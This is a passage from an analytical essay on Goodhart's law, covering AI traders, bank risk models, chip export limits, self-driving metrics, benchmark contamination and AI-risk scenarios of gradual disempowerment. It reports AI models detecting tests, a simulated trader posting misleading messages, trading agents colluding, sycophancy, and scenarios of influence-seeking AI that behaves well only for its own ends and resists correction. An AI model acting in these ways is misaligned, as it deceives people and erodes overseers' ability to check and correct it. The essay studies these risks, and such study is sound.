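Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in finance, such as leverage and opacity. AI processes information better and faster, relies on common data, and strengthens each firm's incentive to do what others do. They conclude that crises will become faster and more severe, and that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how effectively the authorities respond.

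Faster trading could leave a central bank less time to stop a sell-off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two funds hold the same asset. If both keep it, each ends up with 100. If one sells, it gets 95 and the other is left with 70, and if both sell, each gets 80. A fund should hold only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold. News that lowers both funds' estimates of this probability from 70% to 65% will make both sell, although the asset is as good as before. Human managers might take days to work this out, which gives a central bank time to lend money or calm the market, while programs that read the same data might take minutes.

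One test of how alike the programs would be comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations and removed the part of each answer that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over many traders would bring that close to zero if the remainders were independent, but the models tended to deviate in the same direction, so it could not fall below 0.010. More capable pairs of models were more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. But seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs, so these comparisons need testing on many more models.

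Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset. In the first version, the price followed true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In a second version, every AI trader received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When true value rose from 100 to 120, a trader who believed the comments would put it at about 92 to 96 and sell at 100 instead of buying. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in the simulation, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

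The test was severe because everyone read the same false claims and no better-informed trader was present to profit from correcting the price. By contrast, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that AI traders did not produce the large bubbles seen in experiments with people. In Federal Reserve experiments cited in the November survey, AI agents also followed the crowd less than people did, though they could be led to herd by instructions that guided them towards maximum profit. The survey also describes a simulated trader that learned to post misleading messages on a social feed, which raised its profit by about 50%. Shared information could therefore mislead traders through deliberate manipulation as well as honest mistakes.

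Central banks take the possibility seriously but have not reported that it has happened. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Use of AI agents is spreading quickly, and 52% of finance firms in a survey cited by Seers (2026) already used them. However, trading firms mostly gave agents lower-risk work such as research, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in a June speech (*Agents of change*).

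The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the world's financial system, is currently more worried about cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 ministers and central bank governors in August, calling on financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reports that in October the FSB issued 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Central banks are also building a test, *Project Logos*, that will place AI portfolio managers in a simulated market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank.

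### Why later shocks did less damage

There is a good case that regulators and banks have learned from these crises. After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. In March 2020 the exchanges halted all share trading on four days, and the market fell by about a third without another flash crash. Banks also hold much more capital and cash than they did in 2007. In an April 2026 speech, Breeden credited these reforms with much of the financial system's resilience through a pandemic, wars and energy shocks, according to investingLive (2026).

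In autumn 2026, markets faced a small test of the same kind as August 2007. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets use high leverage and similar strategies. When some of them cut their positions, they contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited, and British markets worked well.

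These defences have weak points. Pauses in trading give people time to think, but they don't correct a false belief that everyone shares. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors had rushed to sell before it could take effect. In March 2020, central banks spent enormous sums, so the recovery can't be credited to the pauses alone. Capital protects banks, but Breeden warned that risk has moved to less regulated firms. Variety among traders is probably the best protection against a spiral, but each firm has a reason to buy the most capable model, and Ross and colleagues' results suggest that capable models may trade alike even when they come from different companies.

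Three crises are weak evidence for a general law about optimization and collapse. The August 2007 crisis and the mortgage crash were not independent, since trouble in mortgages probably set off both. Researchers also study these episodes because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the markets where firms relied just as heavily on a risk model without a crisis. Without that count, no one can estimate how often pressure on a measure of risk ends in sudden failure. The good record of circuit breakers and capital buffers is also limited evidence, because it comes from markets in which people still made most of the important decisions.

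## Companies, regulators and the numbers written into rules

The hedge funds of August 2007 lost money because their own risk measures were wrong. A bank that reports its risk to a regulator, however, can gain from a measure that understates that risk.

### One borrower, two estimates

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Before 2007, the requirement for a German company loan was usually a flat rate. An international agreement, Basel II, then let banks use their own models, once a supervisor had approved them, to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs for the loan. The estimate is the proxy, and the goal is enough capital to cover the losses that actually occur.

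Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks' estimates of default risk became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data adopted their own models, but those banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. It estimated default risk for both, but the estimate affected capital only under the new rules. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks at once. The researchers could therefore test Goodhart's law about as directly as field data allow, by comparing two estimates for the same company in the same year, only one of which affected a bank's capital.

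The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined how much capital was required. For a typical company, this cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The averages for all loans from these banks between 2008 and 2012 show the same pattern.

| | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
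| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Risk weight under the new formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |

The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement. With a minimum requirement of 8%, a loan of €1 million needs €47,200 of capital at a weight of 59% and €39,200 at 49%. The loans with less capital behind them defaulted slightly more often. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests they knew these borrowers were riskier than the models implied. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

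The underestimates were largest where banks had most to gain, which makes innocent error a poor explanation. They were larger at banks short of capital, and for low-risk borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most. They were also larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

However, the banks don't seem to have simply rewritten their numbers, because a borrower's estimate did not change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new rules. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual defaults than estimates for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possible reason is that loan officers had less incentive to record bad news that only they knew, such as doubts about a company's managers. Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is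 not about outright fraud.

This is both causal Goodhart, because the estimate fell without the risk falling, and adversarial Goodhart, because banks gained at the regulator's expense. It shows no threshold break. Estimates were too low in every year, and the shortfall was 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points larger than for loans where the estimates did not count. The data start after the reform, so they can't show how quickly this gap opened. Banks that adopted their own models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, so more of the country's lending came to depend on the flawed measure.

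### Chips designed to fit the limits

The contest over American chip exports is easier to follow because both sides published their numbers. The US government wants to stop China from using advanced chips to build AI for military purposes. It can't directly observe how each chip is used, so the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sets limits on technical specifications. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wants to sell as many as the law allows.

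| Date | Move | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed above two limits together | Performance 4,800 and connection speed 600 GB/s |
| After October 2022 | Nvidia's A800 | Connection speed 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Licence needed above either of two limits | Performance 4,800, or 1,600 with density 5.92 |
| November 2023 | Nvidia's H20 | Performance 2,368, density 2.9 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for China below two limits | Performance 21,000 and memory speed 6,500 GB/s |
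| November 2026 | Limit on computing rented to Chinese companies | Total performance 12,000,000 |

Performance here is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. To be restricted under the 2022 rule, a chip also needed a fast connection to other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the A800's connection to 400 gigabytes per second, so the chip was legal regardless of its computing speed. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes the bureau's view that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

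A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection limit and added one on density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many weaker chips to do the work of a few strong ones. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) described the new limit as "designed to preempt future workarounds". A lower tier of data-centre chips needed only a notification before export. That tier covered chips with performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6, and chips with performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2.

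The next workaround became public about three weeks later, on 9 November, when *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China and would begin mass production within a month. According to Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* (2023), one of them, the H20, performs 296 trillion operations per second and has a density of 2.9. If those are 8-bit operations, the chip escaped even the notification tier, because its performance under the rule is 2,368 (296 × 8), just over 1% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is below 3.2.

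The density limit made the chip easier to export because it used silicon less efficiently. A performance of 2,368 and a density of 2.9 imply a chip of about 816 square millimetres. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance into 400 square millimetres, the density would have been 5.92 and the chip would have needed a full licence.

Nvidia also improved what the rule no longer measured. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the H20's connection speed as 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the A800's, and its memory speed as higher than that of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. Memory speed matters a lot when a language model generates text, and Patel and colleagues found that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at this task. The limits did hold back the H20's raw computing power, which matters more for training,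 so they were a reasonable proxy for the ability to train models but a bad one for the ability to run models already trained.

### Later rounds, to the end of 2026

Political decisions then became as important as chip design. The US government banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, which argues against the sales, reported that more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, were awaiting export. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a payment to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

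The higher numbers in the January 2026 rule reflect a change in what the government wanted to permit, so they are not evidence that the old measure had failed. But the rule's details do respond to earlier workarounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a limit on memory speed, the feature that had made the H20 so useful. It covered only chips already on sale in the United States, which excluded new chips designed to fit the limits. It also capped exports of a chip to China at half of that chip's American sales and required an independent laboratory to test each shipment.

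Companies could also avoid the limits by renting computing power in other countries instead of importing chips. CSET pointed out this gap after the 2023 revision and expected the bureau to address it within about a year, but the bureau took three. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a total performance above 12,000,000. That equals 2,500 chips at the original limit of 4,800, or about 570 at the January limit of 21,000.

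An operator might split its customers among several data centres to stay below the total, so the rule adds together sites that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. This shows how quickly people start planning around a new number, although the advice is ordinary legal advice and separation may simply make compliance easier.

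The episode is strong evidence of adversarial Goodhart, because a product just over 1% below a limit is unlikely to be there by chance. It is much weaker evidence about harm, since nobody outside the two governments can say how much military capability China gained from the H20, or how much more it would have gained without limits.

### Crashes, disengagements and training runs

The goal in developing self-driving cars is clearer: fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers would cause. California has long required companies to report disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over for safety reasons or the software gives up control. The number depends heavily on where the cars drive. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 50,000 miles in a suburb. If a company drives 100,000 miles split evenly between the two, it reports 51 disengagements.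 If it drives only 10% of those miles in the city, it reports about 12 with the same software. A company can also lower the count by telling test drivers to wait longer before they take over, which could make testing more dangerous.

Crash counts are closer to the goal, and American regulators have collected them for automated vehicles since 2021. A raw count means little without the number of miles and the type of road. Comparisons with human drivers are difficult because people leave many minor crashes unreported, while a self-driving car records nearly everything. Deaths are less likely to go unreported, but they are rare. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. A major software update partway through would make the earlier miles less informative.

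Companies also write the reports. In 2024 the self-driving company Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

Regulators and customers rely heavily on test scores to judge AI models. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard tests had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Such leaks can change rankings. If a model can answer 60% of questions unaided but has seen the answers to 30% of the test, it scores 72% and beats a model that can answer 70% and has seen none of the answers. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

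Gasser and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem unusually severe because models adapt directly to evaluations. That seems too strong, since a model does so only if its developer trains it on the test or something similar, which a developer can take care to avoid. Their point about effort is more persuasive. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. Without that monitoring, nobody can tell whether the tests still predict anything.

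The European Union's AI Act also uses the size of a training run. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and developers of models in this category must assess and reduce serious risks. The number is harder to fake than a test score, since computing power costs money and leaves records. But its relationship to a model's abilities drifts even if nobody games it. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes 0.75 × 10²⁵ two years later and falls below the threshold despite having the same abilities. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which the training total leaves out.

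EU officials have some protection against this, because they can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and can change the threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a similar US threshold in a January 2025 rule, which required export licences for certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The next administration chose not to enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the category for AI models.

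Researchers could look for gaming of the EU threshold by plotting the compute used in the training runs that developers disclose. An unusual cluster just below 10²⁵ would suggest that developers were keeping runs under the threshold deliberately, much as the H20's specifications suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to stay under US export limits.

### Searching the rules with AI

The best field evidence that AI helps organizations exploit a rule comes from hospital software that finds billable conditions. Insurers already use software to counter it. The evidence on tax is thin, and there seem to be no published measurements of how much tax companies avoid because of AI or how many gaps in the law governments have closed with it.

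In 2016, Erik Hemberg and colleagues at MIT published a simulation in which tax schemes and audit policies evolved in response to each other. When auditors learned to catch one form of a known partnership scheme, other forms spread, and the cycle repeated. The researchers proposed that tax authorities use such a model to see the likely response to a new policy before adopting it. In 2023, the US Internal Revenue Service said it had used AI to help choose 75 very large partnerships to audit, which is useful but doesn't close gaps in the law.

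The chip contest is rough evidence that AI might help companies more than regulators. The bureau took a year to revise its first limits, and Nvidia had samples that fitted the new ones within weeks. If AI cut the time needed to analyse a rule from two months to two days, a company could act on the result almost at once. A regulator would still have to consult, draft and defend a new rule, so it might save only two months out of twelve. It could gain more by using AI to search a draft for gaps before publishing it, when they are easy to fix. But because a company needs only one important gap, the regulator would have to find nearly all of them.

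### Secrecy, revision, audits and inquiry

Regulators can keep part of a measure secret. Tax authorities don't publish exactly how they choose returns to audit, and AI evaluators withhold test questions. Secrecy works better for choosing what to inspect than for setting legal limits, because a company can't obey a limit it doesn't know. It also makes mistakes and favouritism harder to challenge, and it doesn't help when a measure drifts without anyone gaming it.

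Changing the measure keeps companies from settling into a workaround. Gasser and colleagues recommend a sunset clause, under which an evaluation lapses unless someone confirms that it still tracks what it should. But changes burden everyone who has to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records a complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 chip rule, and that other companies might give up legitimate trade to be safe. Some companies asked for longer notice. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A regulator that frequently revises its measures therefore has to choose between confusing honest companies and giving the others time to act before the change. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare results from one year to the next, as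 happened with Europe's car tests.

Audits can catch false numbers, but they often check the proxy rather than the goal. The laboratory that tests a chip before export can confirm its speed but not what the buyer will do with it. Penalties must also be large if audits are rare. If gaming a rule saves a company €10 million and auditors catch one case in 20, the fine must exceed €200 million to make gaming unprofitable on average. Even close supervision may not be enough. German supervisors examined each bank's models before approving them and required yearly checks afterwards, but the models' estimates were still too low.

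Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules with less discretion might work better, but banks exploited the simple rules too. Under a flat capital requirement, a loan with a 5% chance of default needs the same capital as one with a 1% chance but earns more interest, so a bank has a reason to choose the riskier loan.

Gasser and colleagues would go further and replace some fixed targets with inquiry. For a platform that now maximizes engagement, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. They would use several measures without combining them into a single score. This process could reveal harms that no existing number covers. But some decisions still need a fixed number, because a customs officer has to decide whether a chip may leave the country and a bank needs to know how much capital to hold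 tomorrow. Broad discretion also gives large companies more to lobby over, and companies could start to treat holding the required meetings as the target.

People can use inquiry and numbers together if somebody keeps checking the numbers against outcomes. Germany's central bank already had a loan register that held different banks' estimates for the same borrower and recorded who later defaulted. Supervisors could have used it to look for banks whose estimates were lower only where capital requirements depended on them. This check is easy because two or three borrowers in every hundred default each year, whereas the accidents that AI safety tests are meant to prevent are much rarer.

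## Arguments about many measures acting on one another

In most of the cases so far, one measure went wrong while the institutions around it kept working. For example, a supervisor can compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults because courts and accountants record defaults fairly honestly. Several writers on AI have asked what would happen if those institutions ran on proxies too, and AI put pressure on all of them at once. They answer with scenarios, which can show that each step could plausibly lead to the next, but not how often such a sequence would happen.

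### Getting what people can measure

The best-known scenario is Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). It assumes that developers have not found a way to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Trial and error then works for goals with quick, measurable results but not for others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap by searching through huge numbers of strategies.

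Christiano lists several proxies that would at first serve people fairly well and later come apart from their goals.

| Who relies on the proxy | Proxy | How AI systems eventually raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors | Their belief that their money is changing the world | Advisers who mislead them |
| Police | Fewer complaints and a greater sense of security | Hiding failures and suppressing complaints |
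| Legislators | Seeming to solve problems | Making problems harder for people to perceive |

Most of these failures are causal, but the capture of regulators is adversarial. The failures also make one another harder to detect. If companies steal more while the police suppress complaints, the theft won't show up in the crime figures.

For a while, people notice such problems and improve the proxies. But as society becomes more complex, this gets too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it to AI systems that also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target. For example, a system that looks for misleading police statistics might be judged by how many it reports. Millions of systems then resist large reforms that would make their targets harder to meet. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so thoughtful observers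 disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that it is.

In Part I, therefore, the gap between measures and intentions widens smoothly. Part II adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while doing so serves that goal. It ends when a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, pushes society past a threshold into a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together and people can't recover.

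Christiano does not present either part as a forecast. He writes in the post that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and in the comments he says he expects people to solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also concedes there that the period described in Part I could be short, perhaps about a year, if AI progress is fast by then.

### The production web

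*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a similar story about companies. Software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, but even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Competition law doesn't help, because its test is how well consumers do, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are harmful, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

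Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. Managers' jobs go first in one version and engineers' jobs in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand more detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure has the same effect in the story, because another company replaces any that holds back. Fixing a single company or AI system would therefore achieve little, so Critch suggests reducing the pressure itself, but admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable.

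Braganza's simulations of competition on a proxy support part of this argument, since competition in them also eliminates competitors who care more about the goal. But the companies in Critch's story start with a flaw. Their real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices when the software was new. Competition spreads and protects this flaw but did not create it. If automated companies reliably did what their shareholders wanted, the story would need another reason why they use up their shareholders' drinking water.

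### Economy, state and culture

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, gives a reason society's usual corrections might all weaken together. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the paper's prediction as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

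These systems normally correct one another. Voters can make a government regulate companies, workers can strike, and journalists can expose both companies and governments. If AI does most of the work, a strike costs a company little. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages loses less by ignoring its citizens. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, people may come to see all this as normal and stop objecting. Each change removes a check on the other two systems.

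*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) centres on this coupling. It argues that each mechanism it describes would stay contained if it affected only one area. It also suggests that governments might miss the larger trend because they keep turning to sectors on the verge of visible collapse, while people's role in the economy shrinks too slowly to cause an emergency.

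A small change in the strength of the links in such a loop can turn a limited decline into one that keeps growing. In an invented example, a loss of 1 in people's economic influence causes a loss of 0.9 in their political influence, which causes a loss of 0.81 in their cultural influence, which takes another 0.73 from their economic influence. The losses shrink with each round, and the total economic loss levels off at about 3.7. If each step instead multiplies the loss by 1.05, the losses grow by about 16% per round and double within five rounds.

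Jedlička objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse. New technology has often provoked resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. If cultural resistance to a loss of influence restores 0.73 of economic influence instead of removing it, the original loss of 1 shrinks to about 0.58. Jedlička adds that countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. The European Union's labour protections might reduce the harm from job losses. Kulveit and co-authors briefly consider revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

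### Chains of measures and independent checks

None of these stories specifies how much information a society loses when its measures depend on one another. In the simplest case, one institution's output becomes another's input. A doctor's note becomes a billing code, the codes determine a hospital's revenue, a rating agency uses that revenue to grade the hospital's bonds, and a pension fund uses the grade to value its savings.

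Suppose ten such links separate a goal from the final number. Everything follows bell curves, and each number has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it and carries no other information about the earlier ones. The correlations multiply, so the final number has a correlation with the goal of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Picking the best of 1,000 options by the first number in the chain gives a goal value 2.9 standard deviations above average, while picking by the tenth gives only 1.1. Yet every institution in the chain could truthfully report that its number closely follows the one it received. The correlation with the goal falls gradually, by 0.10 at the first link and 0.04 at the tenth, so a long chain alone doesn't produce a threshold break.

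Having many measures can also help. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies for the same goal could weaken Goodhart's law, because some of their errors would cancel out. Suppose each of four measures equals the goal plus an independent error with the same variance as the goal. Each measure's correlation with the goal is then 0.71. Averaging the four cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the correlation rises to 1/√1.25, or 0.89.

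| Arrangement | Correlation with the goal |
|---|---|
| Average of four direct measures, independent errors | 0.89 |
| Average of four direct measures, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Average of four direct measures, identical errors | 0.71 |
| One direct measure, half noise | 0.71 |
| End of a four-link chain | 0.66 |
| End of a ten-link chain | 0.35 |

Which case applies depends on what each institution observes. A crude measure of the goal itself tracks the goal better than the last measure in a chain of four good links, so a pension fund might learn more from visiting a few hospitals than from refining its model of bond grades. It also depends on whether the measures' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, even an unlimited number of measures can't raise the correlation with the goal above 0.82, which is less than four measures with independent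 errors achieve.

Shared AI systems threaten this independence. If a hospital, its insurer and its auditor all use the same model to read patients' notes, they may all misread the same note. Ross and colleagues' trading test results correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between models, so this much overlap in errors is realistic. Firms that share an AI system may also start gaming measures at the same time. When firms hold the same positions, a troubled firm's selling can cause losses for all the others, as in August 2007.

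Averaging protects against random error much better than against gaming, because a company that knows all four measures can game all four. If the errors have heavy tails, one huge error can still dominate the average.

Gaming in one institution can also increase the pressure on the next. If schools inflate grades, universities will put more weight on application essays, which gives applicants more reason to have AI write them. If the universities then admit weaker students but still have to meet graduation targets, they have more reason to lower their standards, and employers will trust degrees less. Nobody in this example wants to damage education. Each institution is reacting sensibly to a number that has become less reliable. Hospital billing already works a little like this, since insurers' automatic cuts give honest clinics a reason to buy coding software.

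### Why repairing one measure can backfire

A government that repairs interacting bad measures one at a time may not solve the problem. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956. According to their theory of the second best, if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting more of the other conditions can leave it worse off.

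Suppose a factory has no competitors. Each unit of its product costs 2 to make and does 4 of unmeasured damage to a river. Nobody would buy at a price of 10, and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. The factory earns the most by charging 6 and selling 4 units. Those units are worth 32 to their buyers and cost 24, including the damage, so society gains 8.

Now a competition authority that judges markets by the margin between price and cost brings in rivals. The price falls to 2 and the margin falls from 4 to 0, a perfect result on the authority's measure. Sales double to 8 units, which are worth 48 to their buyers and cost 48 including the damage to the river, so society's gain disappears. The high price was a fault, but it had limited that damage by holding down sales.

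Two bad measures can offset each other in the same way. If hospitals' billing codes overstate illness by 25% and insurers' software cuts every payment by 20%, the hospitals receive the right amount. If an auditor then corrects only the codes, the hospitals are underpaid by 20%.

The theory does not imply that repairs usually do harm. In the factory example, charging for the damage to the river as well as opening the market would have kept the gain of 8. But a better score on the repaired measure does not by itself show that the repair helped. Somebody has to look at the whole outcome, and in Christiano's scenario nobody is left who could do that.

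### Would people notice in time?

Many readers of these scenarios object that people notice bad results and stop. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer work out an ideal diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and used common sense. People have since tried computers on many other problems, and have usually stopped using them where the answers were useless.

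Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops this objection. A slow problem gives people time to understand it and they could use AI to help solve it, whereas a takeover by hostile AI might become obvious only when it is too late to respond. Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. Even without wages, people would own the companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. Davidson therefore thinks a small group gaining extreme power is much more likely, and guesses that either this or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten times as likely as everyone losing control even though alignment works.

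The middle state may also be unstable, which would make a long, slow drift unlikely. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximizing feeds. If they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose almost all control.

The original story does little to explain why correction would stop. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, takes up this gap and gives five possible reasons:

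- An institution that gives up a flawed but profitable AI system loses ground to rivals that keep theirs.
- People who profit from the proxies lobby against reform.
- Most of the available numbers are rising, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems.
- The systems themselves resist correction.

Clarke's historical parallel is the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The parallel shows how individually sensible choices can add up to a loss of control, but the British had aims of their own throughout, so it supports the version with influence-seeking AI better than the version with only bad proxies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Clarke's post,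 thinks dependence on AI systems and resistance by those systems would do most to make the loss of control permanent.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more specific reason. In its economic model, AI takes over routine work and people lose the expertise they used to gain from it. Checking AI's work then gets more expensive, and people can check a smaller share of the economy. The danger in the model is the share of activity that is both misaligned and unchecked. If 10% of AI activity is misaligned and people can check 80% of it, that share is 2%. If they can check only half, the share rises to 5%, even though the AI is no more misaligned. Simulated practice could rebuild some expertise, but only up to what people already know.

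Clarke also worries that AI systems would be harder to catch tampering with a measure because they are harder to understand than human institutions. Shah replies that researchers can inspect an AI model more thoroughly than a person's brain. Specifying what AI replaces narrows the disagreement. Outsiders can still follow memos and meetings if AI takes over individual jobs and leaves the organization as it was, but they may have nothing similar to follow if it replaces a whole institution.

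Some of Davidson's reassurances also depend on the institutions in question. Property and taxes protect people only if the state enforces them, and people without wages would have no other income if it stopped. In trying to make the scenario convincing, Davidson imagines about 20 competing AI companies whose customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful assistants remain on sale, but fewer and fewer people want them. People choose not to hear the warnings available to them, much as the users in OpenAI's tests liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

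Dantzig's vinegar was an easy case because the answer was obviously absurd and the computer could only make suggestions. A false sense of security is harder to detect because it looks the same as a justified one, and an AI system that acts by itself can do so before anyone checks its answer. Even so, dependence doesn't have to become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. In the cases from finance, medicine and the car industry, outsiders could still collect their own data and regulators could still change the rules, even if they took years.

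### Narrow metrics and slow institutions

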